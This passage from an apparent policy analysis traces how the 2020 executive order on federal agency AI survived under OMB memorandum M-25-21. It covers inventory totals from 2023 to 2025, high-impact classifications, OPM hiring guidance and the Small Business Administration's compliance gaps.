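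Brookings is right that the offices and procedures continued, but "reinforce" is too strong a word because several protections for individuals disappeared. Most of these protections had never been in the 2020 order, which requires agencies to respect civil rights but does not require them to test for disparities, notify individuals or let people opt out. On these points, M-25-21 moved back toward the 2020 order.

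In one respect, M-25-21 sets a lower standard than the 2020 order, because it drops M-24-10's rule that benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks. Instead, an agency must document the expected benefits and potential impacts, get comments from an independent reviewer, and have an official sign to accept the risk. The order's second principle still requires the benefits to significantly outweigh the risks, and section 4 of M-25-21 requires agencies to follow the order. An official who wants to argue that a system does more harm than good now has to rely on the order's older and less detailed text.

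### Why Trump kept the order

None of the four documents from early 2025 gives a reason for keeping the 2020 order, so any explanation is an inference.

The simplest explanation for the 2020 order's survival is that Trump had signed it. The list of revocations and the search for more covered only Biden's documents. The administration also claimed the 2020 order as an achievement. Government Technology reported that a fact sheet on Executive Order 14179 cited Trump's earlier guidance for federal agencies. In July 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) credited him with the "first-ever guidance for Federal agency adoption of AI", and continued in nearly the same words the White House had used to announce the 2020 order that December.

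Footnotes in both new memoranda also fit this explanation. They refer agencies to M-21-06, a November 2020 OMB memorandum on regulating private AI, where the Biden-era versions had no such reference. Vought's staff seem to have looked for first-term Trump policies to cite, whether or not they were about agencies' own AI.

Another possible explanation is that statutes already required much of what the order required, including the inventories and some consideration of the nine principles. Note 20 supports this explanation for the inventories. It works less well for the principles, because Young wrote M-24-10 under the same statutes and mentioned the principles once. The duty to fix or retire AI that breaks the principles also stayed in force, though no statute contains it.

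Keeping the order also imposed little burden, since it set no penalties and created no right to sue. The order's text makes this a plausible reason for keeping it, but nothing in the 2025 documents shows that anyone considered that burden.

Finally, OMB had a use for the 2020 order. After Trump revoked Biden's AI and equity orders, it was the only order left on M-24-10's list of presidential principles for agency AI, and Executive Order 14179 supplied no replacement. Vought needed something to cite for "public trust", a phrase in the title of M-25-21 and in the policy section of the 2020 order. This need explains the added references better than the order's light burden does, since a harmless order could have stayed in force without OMB citing it. The better explanation for why the order was never up for revocation is that Trump had signed it.

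## How the order's duties have been carried out since April 2025

The inventory clause in M-25-21 cites only the Advancing American AI Act, but OMB's detailed instructions also cite the 2020 order. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) opens by listing the Act, the 2020 order and M-25-21 as the texts that require agencies to report on their AI. The 2024 instructions had named only the Act and Biden's order as their authority.

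### What agencies had to report

Agencies had to list most AI uses individually, whether they were developing, buying, piloting or already using the AI. They also had to list any use they had retired since the previous inventory. The form has 23 fields, plus nine on safeguards for high-impact AI in full operation. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The form has no field for whether a use meets the order's nine principles, so an agency could complete its inventory without comparing any system with the order.

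OMB let agencies report each of 20 common uses once, however many of their offices had that use, unless a particular use was high-impact. The 20 include transcribing meetings, writing first drafts, generating code and unlocking phones by facial recognition. Two others, AI tools in word processors and route planning with map applications, are the order's examples of commercial products it does not cover. OMB said it included them because agencies could not omit such uses entirely and still "fulfill statutory obligations", so it followed the Act where the Act and the order differed.

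Collective reporting saves work, but the public learns least about some of the most widespread tools, because a chatbot given to 10,000 or more employees could appear in an inventory as a single line. More than three quarters of the large agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to that many employees, according to Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, who was quoted in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article from the federal technology news site FedScoop.

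An agency could withhold an AI use from the public only if sharing it would conflict with law or governmentwide policy, such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details were sensitive, the agency had to publish the rest. OMB kept the 2024 rule against withholding a use to avoid embarrassment, and also barred withholding one to hide inefficiency, legal violations or administrative error.

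OMB first told agencies to submit their inventories by 4 November 2025 and publish them by 2 December, according to internal guidance that FedScoop obtained. The first date fell during a 43-day government shutdown, so OMB moved the deadlines to 22 December and 28 January 2026. The final instructions still contain the 2 December date in a sentence about later updates.

### Inventory totals from 2023 to 2025

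Several agencies reported late for 2024, so OMB published two totals for that year. The table gives both.

| Inventory | AI uses | Agencies | Uses flagged as higher-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | No comparable figure |
| 2024, as of 17 December 2024 | 1,757 | 37 | 227 |
| 2024, as of 23 January 2025 | 2,133 | 41 | 351 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | 445 |

The exact 2023 total comes from a news item, *Federal AI Use Cases Double in 2024, New Report Shows*. That total is consistent with Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which found that agencies reported five times as many uses in 2025 as in 2023. GAO's earlier count of 1,241 uses for fiscal year 2022 does not belong in the series, because it included uses that agencies had withheld from the public.

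Published growth figures differ because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% from 1,757, while Brookings gives 69% from 2,133. The lower total, from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), omits the Justice, Transportation and Education departments and the National Credit Union Administration. Those four account for all 376 uses that OMB had added by late January, so 69% is the fairer comparison.

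The number of agencies in 2025 is less certain. Government Executive counts 56 "submitting agencies", while Brookings counts 41 that documented individual uses. The larger figure may include agencies that had no individual uses to list.

Even the 69% increase overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase. Without NASA, the total rose by about 51%. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it was now listing research it had previously left out. OMB's 2025 instructions still generally excluded basic and applied research, but they added a requirement to list research meant to produce a particular application for an agency's own use.

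More agencies taking part explains only some of the earlier rise, from 2023 to 2024. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) followed 11 agencies and found that their reported AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110. OMB changed the reporting rules between those two years, so some of that growth may reflect better reporting.

Agencies had deployed or were piloting only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses on the 2025 list, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About 9% of the listed uses had been retired. Brookings also notes that the inventories leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative that Trump launched in 2025.

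The entries often contain little detail. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes most descriptions for being only one sentence long and says the public rarely gets a real chance to comment. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether VA dropped safeguards or only stopped describing them.

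### High-impact uses and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies classified 445 of their 2025 AI uses as high-impact, including 215 at VA. High-impact uses made up 12% of the inventory, compared with 16% for the two Biden-era categories in 2024. Part of the fall came from NASA's research entries, which enlarged the total but included almost no high-impact uses.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the two years to test whether agencies had changed their judgments. Agencies mostly carried over their old classifications. Of the uses they had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Eight others gained the label. In more than half of the downgrades, agencies reasoned that the AI did not form the "principal basis" for a decision.

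Agencies also listed 110 uses that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact but that they had decided were not, about one for every four they accepted as high-impact. Friedler told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, because it usually informs a person who then decides. Friedler thought it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all, but that test would bring in many tools with little influence on the outcome.

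Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the information on safeguards that OMB required. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of rights- or safety-impacting uses. The two figures measure different things, because Brookings counted any use with even one missing answer. Martorana's figure also came from the 37-agency inventory, which did not include the Justice Department and its 124 flagged uses.

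Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply M-25-21's minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what steps they had taken and reported its findings in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. VA, NASA, the Labor and State departments, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency had met the requirements. Others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and FedScoop concluded that a few had missed the deadline entirely.

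The Department of Homeland Security was among the late agencies and did not post an updated inventory until July. By then it had filled in most of the missing information on safeguards, according to FedScoop (2026). It had also ended some uses and changed the status of others that it had previously listed as deployed. The 2020 order's duty to fix or retire noncompliant AI was meant to produce roughly this result, although the deadline came from M-25-21 and did not apply to lower-risk AI.

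### Which hiring tools count as high-impact

The "principal basis" test matters especially in hiring, because M-25-21 presumes that AI used to make federal employment decisions is high-impact. On 27 August 2026, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advised agencies on how to apply it. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, which thought that agencies were being "overly cautious" in OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Kupor's memorandum treats four kinds of use as generally not high-impact:

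- drafting position descriptions, job announcements and interview questions;
- supporting decisions about applicants, including screening résumés and summarizing candidates;
- checking that a hiring file is complete before the agency makes a final offer;
- analyzing past hiring as a whole, such as how long it took.

The second is the most contentious. Kupor reasons that if an official independently reviews an applicant's documents and reaches a conclusion from them, the decision is justified by the documents rather than the AI's output. If officials sign off on the output without that review, or record a reason that merely restates the AI's, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

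This test is stricter than the list of four uses suggests, but it fits poorly with the memorandum's aim of faster hiring, because an official who reads every applicant's whole file saves little time. If the official relies on the summaries instead, the tool becomes high-impact. Kupor also tells agencies to check the summaries' accuracy by sampling, but that can't show whether officials read the files.

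Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but told Alder that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without being covered by the safeguards (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). For example, a résumé summary that leaves out relevant experience could do this even when an official makes the final decision.

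Kupor's memorandum does not change M-25-21, which prevails if the two conflict. Agencies must still make their own decisions and document them. A tool found not to be high-impact is still subject to the 2020 order, whose nine principles also cover lower-risk AI. Kupor lists rules that continue to apply to such tools, including those on veterans' preference, accessibility and privacy, but does not mention the principles.

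### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no AI uses for fiscal year 2022. But according to a May 2026 GAO report covered by FedScoop, it had deployed a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programs. GAO's first audit was not designed to find such omissions.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventories for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late. It listed seven uses of AI, all of which officials described as early-stage. GAO recommended that SBA write policies and procedures for meeting the inventory requirements.

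SBA's inspector general then reviewed the agency's progress on OMB's wider AI requirements and published an advisory on 28 September 2026. It credited SBA with "initial steps", according to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, but found that the agency had:

- no finished AI strategy, almost a year after the deadline of 30 September 2025;
- no policy on generative AI;
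- a governance board that had never met;
- no process for identifying high-impact uses.

One of the inspector general's six recommendations was to set up a process for reviewing SBA's policies on information technology, data, privacy and cybersecurity. Under M-25-21, SBA should have brought those policies into line with the 2020 order, among other texts, by 29 December 2025, but nine months later it still needed a process for doing so.

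The advisory also described a pilot, missing from SBA's inventory, to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. Their disagreement does not explain why the pilot was missing, because OMB requires agencies to list pilots whatever their impact. The pilot may have started too late to be included. Bracken connects it with a $300,000 contract that SBA signed with the data company Palantir in January 2026, after agencies had to submit their inventories to OMB. But SBA did not publish its inventory until March and could have added the pilot by then.

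SBA agreed to all six recommendations. Its managers said they had spent the past year improving computer systems and networks, which would make later AI projects possible. Douglas Robertson, the deputy chief information officer, acknowledged that some requirements remained unfinished and wrote that SBA was "actively working" on governance and risk management. The inspector general will close the recommendations only when SBA provides evidence that it has carried them out. That caution seems justified. According to GAO, 16 of the 19 agencies that received recommendations in its 2023 audit had carried out none of them by July 2025.

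### The order's legal standing

OMB was still citing the order as a current authority in early 2026. Its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* describes the government-wide list as "consistent with Section 5" of the order and "pursuant to" the Advancing American AI Act and M-25-21. OMB took this sentence almost word for word from the Biden-era page, replacing M-24-10 with M-25-21. The reporting instructions give the order a stronger role, since they name it as one of the texts that "require" agencies to report.

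The order does not cover independent regulators, so they have no reason to cite it. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) relies on M-25-21 and the AI in Government Act instead.

In July 2025, Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its opening section describes it as building on the 2020 order in the context of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It gives agencies a second set of presidential principles, the "unbiased AI principles", which require the large language models they buy to prioritise truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The reference to the 2020 order gives the new rules a precedent but adds nothing to the older order's duties. OMB issued guidance on the new principles in December 2025, after the 20 November deadline.

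The statutory inventory duty will probably end in February 2028 unless Congress extends it. On 27 April 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a broad AI bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It has sections on agency AI officers and a council for them, and an expiry clause. Inventories do not appear in its section headings, but a section could still require them. In May 2026, the House Small Business Committee advanced a narrower bill that would require SBA to report on its AI use every year.
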